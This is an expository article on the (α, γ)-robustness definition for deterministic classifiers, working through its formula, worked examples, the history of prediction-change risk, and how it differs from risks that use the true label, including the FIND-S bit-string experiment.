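# (α, γ)-robustness of deterministic classifiers and what it misses about adversarial examples

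## The definition and how to read it

In machine learning, (α, γ)-robustness measures how stable a classifier's predictions are under small changes to its inputs. A classifier is (α, γ)-robust if, for a random input from the data distribution, the probability that some point within distance α of it gets a different prediction is at most γ. For example, if α is 0.1 and γ is 0.05, at least 95% of inputs keep their prediction under every change of size 0.1 or less.

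*A unified view on differential privacy and robustness to adversarial examples* (Pinot, Yger and colleagues, 2019) stated the definition in this form. It is meant to measure protection against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to change a classifier's answer. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, 2016) shows two typical cases. In one, a neural network reads a handwritten digit as a 1 and a slightly altered copy as a 3. In the other, a slight alteration to a small colour photograph changes the answer from "automobile" to "truck".

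### The terms and the formula

A deterministic classifier, written h, is a function that gives each input exactly one label, the same every time. Most neural networks for image classification fit this description once training is over: the network computes a score for each label and outputs the label with the highest score. (A randomized classifier draws its answer by chance and needs a modified definition.)

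The inputs come from a distribution D, which specifies how likely each input is. Nobody can write down D for photographs or speech, so researchers treat a test set as a sample from it.

Distance needs a metric, a rule that assigns a number to every pair of inputs. If an input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, common choices are the largest change in any one number (written ℓ∞), the straight-line distance (ℓ2) and the count of numbers that differ (the Hamming distance). The ball B(x, α) is the set of all inputs within distance α of x, including x itself and the points at distance exactly α. *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization* (Pinot, Meunier and colleagues, 2019) describes α as the largest change an attacker can make without anyone noticing.

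In symbols, h is (α, γ)-robust when

Pr over x ~ D ( there exists x′ in B(x, α) with h(x′) ≠ h(x) ) ≤ γ.

In words, when an input x is drawn at random from D, the chance that its ball contains a point x′ that h classifies differently from x is at most γ.

For a fixed x, the statement in the parentheses is false exactly when the highest-scoring label stays the same throughout the ball. Local robustness verification tools try to prove that the label stays the same, one input at a time, as *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* describes for its own 2026 experiments. The probability outside the parentheses, called the prediction-change risk, measures how often the statement is true for a random x. Since γ is only an upper bound on this risk, a classifier that is (α, 0.05)-robust is also (α, 0.2)-robust, and the smallest valid γ is the prediction-change risk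 itself.

### A threshold on the number line

A classifier that takes a single number as input illustrates all of this. Let h(x) be 1 when x is above 0, and 0 otherwise. Let D be the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the distance between two inputs be their absolute difference.

When α = 0.1, an input of 0.7 is safe because every number from 0.6 to 0.8 gets the label 1. An input of 0.05 is unsafe because −0.02 lies within 0.1 of it and gets the label 0. In general, the unsafe inputs are those between −α and α. Their total probability is Φ(α) − Φ(−α), where Φ(α) is the probability that a standard normal number falls below α. By symmetry, this equals 2Φ(α) − 1. At α = 0.1 it is about 0.0797, so h is (0.1, 0.08)-robust but not (0.1, 0.05)-robust.

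| α | smallest valid γ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 8.0% |
| 0.5 | 38.3% |
| 1 | 68.3% |
| 2 | 95.4% |

In the formula, the input x is fixed before the worst x′ is chosen, so the direction of the change can depend on x. In the example, an attacker moves inputs just above 0 down and inputs just below 0 up. If the attacker had to choose one shift in advance and add it to every input, a shift of +0.1 would change the prediction only for inputs between −0.1 and 0, about 4% of all inputs, and a shift of −0.1 would do no better. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) similarly finds that one fixed vector can fool a linear classifier with two balanced classes on at most half of the points.

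*Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) studied this reversed order on real image networks by searching for a single pattern that changes the prediction for most images when added to each of them. For the image classifier CaffeNet, the search found a pattern that changed the predicted label of 93.3% of 50,000 validation images while altering no pixel value by more than 10, on a scale that runs to about 250. This gives a lower bound on γ. Changes tailored to each image work for at least as many images as one fixed change does, so CaffeNet's smallest γ at α = 10 is at least 0.933 on that sample. The converse does not hold, because a classifier can have a large γ even if no single pattern fools many inputs.

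### Pointwise robustness and the curve of γ against α

The table gives six points on a curve, and the curve has a simple meaning. Bastani and colleagues define the pointwise robustness of h at x, written ρ(x), as the distance from x to the nearest point with a different prediction. In the threshold example ρ(x) is just the size of x without its sign. An input fails at radius α when its pointwise robustness is at most α, so, apart from a technicality at the edge of the ball,

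smallest valid γ at α = Pr over x ~ D ( ρ(x) ≤ α ).

The right-hand side is the cumulative distribution of pointwise robustness, which gives the share of inputs whose prediction changes at some point within distance α. Given a test set and a way to compute ρ, one can estimate this share by counting the inputs with ρ ≤ α. Computing ρ exactly is usually intractable for a neural network, so Bastani and colleagues used an approximation.

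The smallest γ for which a classifier is (α, γ)-robust never decreases as α grows, because a larger ball contains every point of a smaller one. An (α, γ)-robust classifier therefore remains so if α shrinks or γ grows. At α = 0, the ball contains only x, and a deterministic classifier always gives x the same label, so the smallest γ is 0.

The technicality arises when changed predictions occur at distances arbitrarily close to ρ(x) but not at ρ(x) itself. In the threshold example with x = −0.1, numbers just above 0 have the label 1, and their distance from x can be arbitrarily close to 0.1, but 0 itself has the label 0. So ρ(−0.1) is 0.1, although the ball of radius 0.1 around −0.1 contains no changed prediction. (This does not happen at +0.1, because 0 has the other label.) Under the normal distribution, a single number has probability zero, so the two sides of the equation are equal. They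 can differ when D gives a single point positive probability. If half of all inputs were exactly 0, those inputs would have pointwise robustness 0, but the smallest γ at α = 0 would still be 0.

When the inputs are discrete, the curve rises in steps. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) derived a formula for the prediction-change risk of classifiers that read a string of bits and answer 1 only if certain bits are all 1. Every string is equally likely, and distance is the number of flipped bits. By this formula, a classifier that checks three bits has a smallest γ of 1/2 at one flip, 7/8 at two and 1 at three. The value at one flip is 1/2 because a single flip can change the answer for the one string in eight whose checked bits are all 1 and for the three in eight with exactly one checked bit equal to 0.

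The area between the curve and the level 1 equals the mean of ρ, which is the average distance to the nearest change. This is about 0.80 in the threshold example and 1 + 1/2 + 1/8 = 1.625 flips for the three-bit classifier. Diochnos and colleagues prove the corresponding sum formula for a related risk that involves the true label.

A single pair (α, γ) is one point on this curve and leaves most of the rest undetermined, so several researchers prefer to report the whole curve. The 2019 version of *Adversarial Robustness Curves* proposed treating robustness as a function of perturbation size. *Adversarial Frontiers*, in a 2026 evaluation method, uses a similar curve as the main tool for judging robustness, but counts the inputs that remain correctly classified. Its curve therefore starts at the classifier's ordinary accuracy, whereas the share of unchanged predictions starts at 100%. In *Robustness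 Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Hoos and van Rijn study how verified robustness varies across inputs. Two points would be enough to reconstruct the whole curve if the critical distances followed a log-normal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), but they found that the distances did not follow one for most adversarially trained networks, meaning those trained on adversarial examples.

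### What γ = 0 requires

When γ is 0, the inputs whose ball contains a point with a different prediction have total probability zero. A constant classifier, which gives every input the same label, meets this condition at every α. For any other classifier, whether the condition holds depends on D.

On real-valued inputs, every classifier with at least two labels has points where the prediction changes within the α-ball, for any α > 0. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves this with a short argument. On a straight line between two points with different labels, the label must change somewhere. Around that place, there are points on the line with different labels that are less than α apart, so each lies in the other's ball.

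For every α above 0, γ must also be above 0 if D has positive density around some point z on the decision boundary, as the normal distribution does everywhere. Being on the boundary means that every ball around z, however small, contains more than one label. Any x closer to z than α has one of these small balls inside its own ball of radius α, so it has a changed prediction within reach and counts towards γ. These x fill a ball around z, so together they have positive probability, whereas a few isolated points could have probability zero. A smaller α brings γ closer to zero, as in the table.

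An example from Izza and Marques-Silva shows how much the smallest possible γ depends on D. They trained a classifier on five numbers: 0, 0.3 and 0.4, with label 0, and 0.7 and 1, with label 1. The trained classifier switches its label at about 0.6946, 0.0054 away from the nearest training point. If D consists of those five numbers with equal weight, no input fails at α = 0.005, and γ can be 0. If D is instead uniform between 0 and 1, the smallest γ at the same α is 1%.

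Their own, harsher conclusion is that a test that samples a dataset and finds no failing points cannot show that a classifier is robust, because such points always exist. They add that inputs that are unlikely under a distribution can still occur, and that a distribution inferred from data may be wrong. This is a good argument against reading γ = 0 as a guarantee for every possible input. It is much weaker against (α, γ)-robustness as written, which is only a claim about random inputs from a stated D, though D may still be wrong.

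A classifier can be useful and still reach γ = 0 if D leaves a gap between the classes. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, prove that two points with different labels, both robust at radius α, must lie more than 2α apart. Otherwise the midpoint would belong to both balls and would need both labels. In the other direction, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, show that if the true classes lie at least 2r apart, some classifier is both correct and robust at radius r on all the data. (With a ball that includes its edge, the gap has to be slightly larger than 2r, or the midpoint problem returns.)

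Yang and colleagues also measured such gaps, using the largest change in any pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. In CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the closest two training images from different classes were 0.212 apart, while experiments typically used an attack radius of 0.031. For the handwritten digits of MNIST, the gap was 0.737 and the usual radius 0.1. In SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, the gap was 0.094 and the radius 0.031, after they removed three duplicate or very noisy images out of 73,257. The images in these sets are therefore far enough apart to allow γ = 0 at the usual radii. It is harder to know whether the same holds for D, because closer pairs may exist but be too rare to appear in a sample. The theorem also proves only that the classifier exists, not how to train it.

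Leino and colleagues built networks that avoid the problem with an extra output meaning "not certified". The network gives this output in a strip between the classes, and their version of robustness requires only that two nearby points not get different ordinary labels. If we count the extra output as another label under (α, γ)-robustness, the edge of the strip is a decision boundary like any other.

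### The working parts

Five parts of the formula do the work:

- The comparison of two predictions, h(x′) ≠ h(x). The correct label appears nowhere in it.
- The ball B(x, α). The metric and the radius together settle which changes count as small.
- The words "there exists". A single point with a changed prediction is enough, even if, as Diochnos and colleagues point out, finding it is computationally infeasible.
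- The exception γ. It limits the total probability of the inputs that fail, whichever inputs those are.
- The single fixed label that h gives each input, which makes "a different prediction" a yes-or-no matter.

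## Where the definition came from and why it is the baseline

The definition dates from 2019, but most of its parts are older. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), the paper that gave adversarial examples their name, already contains the comparison of two predictions. Szegedy and colleagues expected a good image classifier to ignore tiny changes, because a tiny change does not turn a picture of one object into a picture of another. To test this, they took an image x and a label l that the network did not give it, and looked for the shortest change r such that

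h(x + r) = l,

with every pixel of x + r still between 0 and 1. They measured the length of r as a straight-line distance. If one repeats the search for every label other than h(x) and keeps the shortest r, its length is the pointwise robustness ρ(x).

Finding the shortest r exactly is hard, so they instead minimized a weight c times the size of r, plus a loss that is small when the network gives l a high score. They did this with L-BFGS, a standard method for minimizing smooth functions, and searched for a value of c at which the network classified the perturbed input as l. For a neural network, this method only approximates the shortest r, and the resulting r can be longer than necessary.

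Even so, the changes were small. One of their networks read MNIST digits and made no errors on its training images. Changes with a root-mean-square size of 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, made it misclassify every one of them. Larger random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, caused no errors.

Szegedy and colleagues describe such results in two ways, as a change in the network's prediction and as an error on an image it had classified correctly. Both descriptions fit their experiments because they assumed that an imperceptible change normally doesn't alter the true class. Later authors had to choose between the two descriptions.

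### From an average distance to a frequency

The figure of 0.058 is an average, so it does not show how many images lie close to a changed prediction. In 2016 Bastani and colleagues proposed two more informative statistics, both of which ignore changed predictions farther than a chosen distance α from the input. The first, adversarial frequency, is the share of inputs with ρ(x) ≤ α. Except in edge cases, this equals the smallest valid γ in the (α, γ) definition, which appeared three years later.

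The second, adversarial severity, is the average of ρ(x) over the inputs that fail:

severity at α = E[ ρ(x) | ρ(x) ≤ α ].

A low severity is bad because it means the failing inputs need only a small change. For the threshold on the number line with α = 1, the severity is about 0.46.

Severity depends on information that a single pair (α, γ) leaves out. Suppose that two classifiers both fail on 5% of images at α = 20, on the usual pixel scale from 0 to 255. One may need changes of 19 and the other changes of 1, yet both are (20, 0.05)-robust. The whole curve of γ against α does determine the severity. If F(t) is the frequency at radius t, then

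severity at α = α − (area under F from 0 to α) / F(α).

Bastani and colleagues think frequency is usually more important than severity, because a classifier with a low frequency is stable on most inputs, however badly it does on the rest. They would use severity to compare networks with similar frequencies.

### One network, three attacks

These statistics arose from a concern about how researchers tested defences. Researchers typically ran an attack, an algorithm that searches for adversarial examples, on a network. They added the examples it found to the training data, trained the network further, and ran the same attack again. If the attack now found fewer examples, they concluded that the network had become more robust, but it might have learned to resist only that attack.

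Bastani and colleagues checked this with a second attack of their own. It works on networks built from rectified linear units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into 0. As long as no unit switches between the two, every score the network computes is a linear function of the pixels. The attack therefore searches only the region around x in which no unit switches. Within that region, the condition that some other label has the highest score becomes a set of linear inequalities. Minimizing the largest pixel change under those inequalities is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. To save time, the attack aims only at the label with the second-highest score. It took about 1.5 seconds per image on the smaller of their two networks.

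Both shortcuts can make the attack miss a closer input at which the prediction changes. Its estimate of ρ(x) is therefore never too low, except for the effect of rounding pixels to whole numbers, and its estimate of the frequency is never too high. The same is true of the L-BFGS search it was compared with.

The main test used LeNet, a small image network, on the 10,000 test images of MNIST with α = 20. Bastani and colleagues also made two more versions of the network by giving each two rounds of extra training. One version trained on adversarial examples from the L-BFGS search, and the other on examples from the linear program.

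| Network | Test accuracy | Frequency by L-BFGS | Frequency by linear program | Severity by L-BFGS | Severity by linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LeNet | 99.08% | 1.32% | 7.15% | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| After training on L-BFGS examples | 99.15% | 0.99% | 6.97% | 10.9 | 12.4 |
| After training on linear-program examples | 99.23% | 1.12% | 5.03% | 12.2 | 11.7 |

The network with L-BFGS training is the most robust of the three when measured with the L-BFGS search, with a quarter fewer failures than the original network. But it is hardly better than the original when measured with the linear program, so Bastani and colleagues conclude that it overfitted to the attack it trained on.

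The case for the network trained on linear-program examples is a little weaker than the percentages suggest. It also does best on the attack it trained on, where its failures fell from 715 images to 503. On the attack it did not train on, failures fell from 132 to 112, a reduction of 20 images (15%). The network trained on L-BFGS examples reduced failures on its unfamiliar attack from 715 to 697, or by 18 images (2.5%). Training on linear-program examples therefore does seem to improve robustness more generally, but the independent evidence for that is only 20 images.

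The severity columns are also easy to misread. After training on linear-program examples, the severity measured by the linear program got worse, from 12.4 to 11.7, although far fewer images failed. This can happen without any image becoming easier to attack. If the 212 images that no longer fail had needed changes of about 14 on average, removing them alone would lower the mean to 11.7.

Bastani and colleagues also tried a third attack, the signed gradient method, which takes one step and changes every pixel by the same amount, up or down according to the slope of the loss. With a step of 20, it found one adversarial example in the whole test set for the original LeNet. So for the same network, images and α, the estimated frequency was 0.01%, 1.32% or 7.15%, depending on the attack.

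The CIFAR-10 experiment used a larger network, network-in-network, with an accuracy of 91.31%. The linear program found inputs that changed the prediction for 61.5% of the test images (the frequency), at an average distance of only 2.82 (the severity). One round of training on these inputs lowered the frequency to 59.6%, raised the severity to 3.88 and reduced accuracy to 90.35%.

The words "there exists" in the definition make γ depend only on the classifier, the distribution and the ball. If robustness instead meant the share of inputs on which a particular attack fails, LeNet would have three different values, and the ranking of the two retrained networks would depend on the attack. Under the actual definition, each attack gives a lower bound on the same γ, and the highest bound is the most informative. For LeNet at α = 20, the smallest γ on the test images is at least 7.15% and may be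 much higher. Researchers still need an attack or a proof to measure it.

### Naming the risk and bounding it

By 2018 the literature contained several similar-sounding definitions. Diochnos and colleagues sorted them by what each one compares with h(x′), the prediction at the altered point. If a definition compares it with h(x), the prediction at the original point, they called the resulting probability prediction-change risk, which they traced to Szegedy and colleagues, among others. For general use, they preferred a definition based on the true label of x′. They also distinguished risk, a probability at a fixed radius, from robustness, an average distance. In these terms, Szegedy and colleagues had measured robustness, while the adversarial frequency of 2016 is a risk.

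Pinot and colleagues introduced the symbol γ the next year, in February 2019, while studying networks that add random noise to their computations. They generalized prediction-change risk to such networks and required the result to be at most γ. Pinot and colleagues first wrote out the version for deterministic classifiers by itself in June, in a short note linking robustness to differential privacy (a mathematical standard for protecting the people in a database). They observed that no broadly accepted definition of robustness seemed to exist, and called prediction-change risk "a suitable start-point". In the note, the deterministic definition is a step toward the randomized one.

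Bounding prediction-change risk by γ turns a number that one reports into a property, (α, γ)-robustness, that a classifier either has or lacks once α and γ are fixed. The mathematical step is tiny, and it matters less in the setting that Pinot and colleagues cared about, since their theorems on noisy networks and on privacy all take γ = 0. Deterministic classifiers usually need γ > 0 to meet the definition.

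### Reasons for starting here

Pinot and colleagues do not argue at length for their starting point, but several reasons support it, some better than others.

The most practical reason is that the definition requires no labels for altered inputs. The ball around a photograph contains far too many points for anyone to label, but running the classifier on x and x′ is enough to show whether the prediction changed. The original input x needs no label either, so a company could estimate γ from the unlabelled images that its users upload.

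This advantage is smaller on an ordinary test set, where every x has a label and one can compare h(x′) with that label instead of h(x). Diochnos and colleagues also object to choosing a definition for its convenience. They think one should first define the right quantity and then look for ways to approximate it, and that prediction change may be one such approximation when the true label of x′ is unavailable. This is a fair objection to treating the definition as the definitive account of adversarial examples. It is a weaker objection to using the definition as a baseline, because people should be able to compute a baseline from what they have.

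A second reason is that the definition separates stability from accuracy. Consider a classifier whose robust accuracy, the share of inputs that it gets right at every point of the ball, is 50%. It might be right on half of all inputs and completely stable, or right on all of them and unstable on half. The first classifier needs better predictions and the second needs steadier ones, and robust accuracy alone cannot tell them apart. Accuracy and prediction-change risk together can. They also put limits on robust accuracy, because an input counts towards it exactly when the classifier gets x right and never changes its answer within the ball:

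accuracy − risk ≤ robust accuracy ≤ 1 − risk.

At α = 20, perturbations change the CIFAR-10 network's predictions for at least 61.5% of test images, so its robust accuracy is at most 38.5%. This can't be inferred from its ordinary accuracy of 91.31%.

A robust classifier need not be accurate, as Pinot and colleagues warned in their February paper. Their example is a randomized classifier that gives every label the same probability whatever the input, which makes it perfectly stable but no better than guessing. Anyone who reports γ should therefore also report accuracy.

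Comparing two predictions also avoids a question that Mu and Lim (2025) raise in *Get Global Guarantees*. They count x′ as an adversarial example only if the classifier is right about x and wrong about x′, and then ask whether x is the adversarial point when the classifier is wrong about x and right about a neighbour. Comparing predictions is symmetric, so if the predictions for x and x′ differ, both inputs count as unstable.

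The June note states the definition for any metric space, so it covers bit strings and words as well as images. The February version was narrower because it added a perturbation to x, and words cannot be added. The formula doesn't even need a metric, only a set of permitted alternatives for each input. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) works with such sets directly, under the name "perturbation map". The definition is this general because it leaves open which changes matter, and someone still has to decide that for each application.

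The exception γ makes the requirement possible to meet when some inputs lie next to a decision boundary. Leino and colleagues avoid the same problem by adding a "not certified" output. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) describes a third approach, which limits how far the network's scores may differ between any two nearby inputs. That condition covers every input, but the predicted label can still change when two labels have nearly equal scores. Allowing a share γ of failures keeps the requirement about the label that the user receives.

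A test set of 10,000 images is enough to estimate γ with little sampling error. LeNet's frequency of 7.15% on a set of that size has a standard error of about 0.26 percentage points, so a second such set would probably give a similar figure. The choice of attack, however, changed the figure by almost six points. Mu and Lim note that even an MNIST image can have more than 10^200 neighbours, too many to check. Adding test images reduces the sampling error but doesn't correct for changed predictions that the attack misses.

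The last reason is that (α, γ)-robustness is a useful check on more general definitions. A deterministic classifier is a randomized one that puts all its probability on a single label, so a definition for randomized classifiers should agree with (α, γ)-robustness in that case. Pinot and colleagues show that theirs does, if the distance between any two different outputs is set to 1. The check is weak, though, because many different generalizations could pass it.

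### Where authors start now

Recent papers still begin from the same comparison. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, first present a changed prediction as a common way to define an adversarial example, then give versions that use a true label. They consider all the versions nearly equivalent when the classifier is accurate and the changes are small. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) describes robustness as typically requiring the same prediction for all inputs within the permitted distance, and *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) also opens with stable predictions under small changes. Both then measure how often random changes alter the prediction.

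*A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) also uses this idea, under new terms. It assigns each input an "escape energy", the smallest perturbation that takes it to the decision boundary. The inputs with an energy of at most δ form the "escape set", and Huang studies how the probability of this set grows with δ. If energy is measured as distance, this gives the same curve as γ against α, except for points exactly on the boundary. Huang argues that margins, robust accuracies, certificates and attack success rates each record only one aspect of robustness.

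Other authors define robustness relative to the true label. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* defines robust error over labelled examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a general theory of deep learning, defines robust risk by whether the classifier is correct throughout the ball.

Some papers use both starting points. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 229 trained models, first describes robustness as giving the same prediction throughout a small region. The next sentence defines an adversarial example as a point in that region whose prediction differs from the true label. The paper's formula for robustness to random changes also uses the true label, although the paper explains it as the probability that the prediction stays the same. The two readings agree when the classifier is right about the original input, but if it gives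 the same wrong label throughout the region, the formula gives a robustness of zero even though the prediction never changes.

The definition is a baseline because many authors start from it or a close variant, but the field has not settled on it. Wang and colleagues analysed more than 400 papers and found no agreed definition of robustness for a network as a whole. Mu and Lim write that "there has never been an agreement" on which metric truly represents robustness. They compare six candidate metrics, all of which involve the true label, and suggest that robustness may not have to be a rate.

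Part of this disagreement is about measurement. Three of the six candidates are the failure rate of an attack, the accuracy that remains under attack, and the share of inputs with a certificate (a proof that no point in the ball changes the prediction). These are mainly practical substitutes for a fourth, the probability that the classifier is right about an input and no adversarial example exists near it, which is intractable to compute. Mu and Lim warn that ranking models by attack results may give a different order from ranking them by this probability. There was already some evidence of this nine years earlier, from the two retrained versions of LeNet. The remaining two candidates replace "no adversarial examples" with "few enough", so the disagreement there is about what robustness should mean.

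## What is lost by leaving out the true label

Prediction-change risk depends on the classifier h, the distribution and the ball, but not on the true labels. Showing what this omits requires a second function, c, which gives every input its true label. For a photograph, c(x) might be the label that careful people would agree on. Treating c as a function assumes that every input, even an altered one, has exactly one true label, which is doubtful for some blurred or noisy images.

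Diochnos and colleagues define three risks that differ only in the label they compare with h(x′). Each is the probability that, for a random input x, some point x′ in the ball B(x, α) meets that risk's condition in the table.

| Risk | Condition on x′ |
|---|---|
| Prediction-change risk | h(x′) ≠ h(x) |
| Corrupted-instance risk | h(x′) ≠ c(x) |
| Error-region risk | h(x′) ≠ c(x′) |

Corrupted-instance risk suits cases where someone corrupts x before the classifier receives it, and the classifier should still recover the original label. Error-region risk is the probability that a random input lies within distance α of a point in the error region, the set of all inputs that h gets wrong. At α = 0, prediction-change risk is 0, while corrupted-instance risk and error-region risk both equal the ordinary error rate.

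*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) uses different names for the two risks that involve c. It calls error-region risk "exact in the ball", because h must match c at every point of the ball, and corrupted-instance risk "constant in the ball", because h must give the single label c(x) throughout the ball.

### When the three risks agree

The risks are equal if h is correct on the original inputs and truth proximity holds, meaning that the true label is constant within each ball.

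The proof uses each condition once. If h(x) = c(x), then comparing h(x′) with h(x) is the same as comparing it with c(x), so prediction-change risk equals corrupted-instance risk. If c(x′) = c(x) for every x′ in the ball, then comparing h(x′) with c(x) is the same as comparing it with c(x′), so corrupted-instance risk equals error-region risk. Both equalities still hold if the conditions fail only on a set of x with probability zero.

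By the same reasoning, the risks can differ only by a limited amount when the conditions hold approximately. Corrupted-instance risk is 1 minus robust accuracy, so by the limits given earlier it is at least the prediction-change risk and exceeds it by at most the error rate. Corrupted-instance risk and error-region risk can differ only on inputs whose ball contains more than one true label. The probability of such inputs is the prediction-change risk of c, so the two risks differ by at most that amount.

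If a classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs and the true label changes inside 2% of the balls, all three risks lie within 3 percentage points of one another. This supports the view of Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues that the definitions nearly coincide for accurate classifiers and small changes. However, a difference of 3 points is small compared with a risk of 60% but very large compared with a claimed γ of 0.1%.

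An example shows what happens when each condition fails. Suppose the inputs are −1 and +1, equally likely, and α is 0.5. A rule with threshold t labels numbers above t as 1 and all others as 0.

| True rule c | Classifier h | Prediction-change | Corrupted-instance | Error-region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| threshold 0 | threshold 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| threshold 0 | always 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| threshold 0.6 | threshold 0.6 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
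| threshold 0.6 | threshold 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

Truth proximity holds when the true threshold is 0. The classifier that always answers 1 is then wrong about −1, but prediction-change risk does not count this error because the answer never changes.

When the true threshold is 0.6, truth proximity fails, because moving +1 to 0.55 changes its true label from 1 to 0. A classifier with the same threshold correctly changes its prediction, so its prediction-change risk is 50%. A classifier with threshold 0 also labels both original inputs correctly. Because it still predicts 1 at 0.55, its prediction-change risk is 0, even though that prediction is wrong. Gourdeau and colleagues draw a case like this second one to show that corrupted-instance risk can be zero when error-region risk is not.

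Truth proximity is therefore the more important of the two conditions. If it holds, prediction-change risk never overestimates error-region risk and underestimates it by at most the error rate, which can be measured on an ordinary test set. If it fails, prediction-change risk can be too high or too low, and the gap can't be measured on a test set because the altered points have no labels.

### A constant classifier and a perfect one

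A constant classifier is (α, 0)-robust for every α. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, object to the prediction-change comparison because a network that always makes the same incorrect prediction would satisfy it. They compare h(x′) with c(x) instead.

On a dataset with ten equally common classes, a constant classifier's accuracy of 10% makes the problem obvious. The problem is harder to notice when one class is rare. If 1% of medical scans show a tumour, a classifier that labels every scan "healthy" has an accuracy of 99% and a γ of 0, so reporting both doesn't reveal that it misses every tumour. Its corrupted-instance risk is also only 1%, however large α is. Error-region risk counts the tumour scans and also every healthy scan within α of a possible scan showing a tumour.

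A perfect classifier, with h = c everywhere, has the opposite problem. Its error-region risk is 0 at every α, because no change to an input can produce a wrong answer. But its prediction-change risk is the probability that the true label changes somewhere within distance α of the input. In the earlier example of a threshold at 0 and normally distributed inputs, this is 8.0% at α = 0.1.

*Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (Liu, 2026) calls a perturbation relevant if it changes the true class and irrelevant if it does not. A good classifier should change its answer under a relevant perturbation and keep it under an irrelevant one. Prediction-change risk counts every change of answer as a failure, even when the perturbation is relevant.

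Gourdeau and colleagues give the parity function as an extreme case. It outputs 1 if the number of ones among certain bits is odd, and 0 otherwise. Flipping any one of those bits changes the correct answer for every input, so a perfect classifier has a prediction-change risk of 100% when a single flip is allowed. Parity checks can detect transmission errors because of this sensitivity.

For many image problems, (α, γ)-robustness can reasonably leave out the true label if α is too small to change it, although some handwritten digits are only a small change away from another digit. For parity, any α that allows even one flip is too large, because flipping a single bit changes the true label.

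### A rule that checks ten bits

Monotone conjunctions lie between these extremes. Like the three-bit classifier described earlier, they output 1 only if certain bits are all 1. Diochnos and colleagues chose them because they are simple enough for exact calculation.

Suppose the classifier checks k bits and every string of bits is equally likely. If i of the checked bits are 0, with i at least 1, the answer is 0, and an attacker has to flip all i of them to change it. If none is 0, the answer is 1 and a single flip changes it. With α flips, where α is at least 1, the attacker can therefore change the prediction for every string with at most α zeros among the checked bits. There are C(k, i) ways to place i zeros among k bits, so

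prediction-change risk = 2^(−k) × [ C(k, 0) + C(k, 1) + … + C(k, α) ].

For k = 10 and three flips, this is (1 + 10 + 45 + 120) / 1024, or about 17.2%.

If the ten-bit rule is also the true rule, all of these changes of prediction are correct. A rival classifier that always answers 0 is right on 99.9% of strings, because only one string in 1,024 has all ten bits equal to 1. The two classifiers have very different risks:

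| Flips allowed | True rule: prediction-change and corrupted-instance | True rule: error-region | Always 0: prediction-change | Always 0: corrupted-instance | Always 0: error-region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 17.2% | 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 17.2% |
| 5 | 62.3% | 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 62.3% |

The percentages are the same for both classifiers because they come from the same strings. When an attacker turns all ten checked bits into ones, the true rule correctly outputs 1, while the constant classifier still outputs 0.

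Corrupted-instance risk also ranks the constant classifier "always 0" above the correct rule. Gourdeau's thesis, *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023), proves this for every monotone conjunction when the adversary can flip one bit. Fully minimizing this risk in training would therefore favor the constant classifier, so knowing the true label of the original input is not enough to fix the problem.

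### The FIND-S experiment

A learning algorithm can produce a nearly constant rule without anyone intending it. Diochnos and colleagues showed this with FIND-S, a standard method for learning conjunctions. FIND-S starts with a rule that requires every bit to be 1. For each training example with the true label 1, it drops the bits that are 0 in that example, because the true rule cannot require them to be 1. Examples with the label 0 do not change the rule.

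They used strings of 100 bits and 7,232 random training examples, enough to guarantee an error rate of at most 1% with probability at least 95%. They tried 30 sizes of target (the true rule), from 1 variable to 100, with 500 runs for each. In every run they drew a new target and training set, then estimated robustness on another 10,000 strings. Robustness is again the average number of bit flips needed.

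For targets of one to eight variables, FIND-S always found the exact rule, so error-region robustness was infinite. For targets of 20 or more, it almost always kept all 100 variables, because it drops variables only when a training example has the label 1. A random string satisfies a 20-variable target about once in a million, so a training set of 7,232 has less than a 1% chance of containing such an example.

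The resulting rule outputs 1 for only one of the 2^100 strings. An attacker has to turn about 50 zeros into ones to change its prediction for a typical string, which matches the experiment's prediction-change robustness of about 50 flips. Corrupted-instance robustness was almost the same. Error-region robustness was only about half the target's size, or roughly 10 flips for a 20-variable target, because the attacker only has to set the target's own variables to 1. The true label then becomes 1, while the learned rule still outputs 0 because some of the other 80 bits are 0.

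The contrast is even sharper at a fixed radius. With a 20-variable target and ten flips, the formula above gives the learned rule a prediction-change risk of about 1.5 × 10^(−17), and its ordinary error rate is about one in a million. Someone who saw only its accuracy and its γ would think it almost flawless, yet for 59% of strings, ten flips are enough to reach a point where the rule is wrong.

The rule looks so stable because it has learned almost nothing about when to output 1. Every variable it checks unnecessarily is one more bit an attacker may have to flip to change its output. Diochnos and colleagues prove that the average distance to a changed prediction is k/2 + 2^(−k) for a rule with k variables, so longer rules seem more robust whatever the true labels are.

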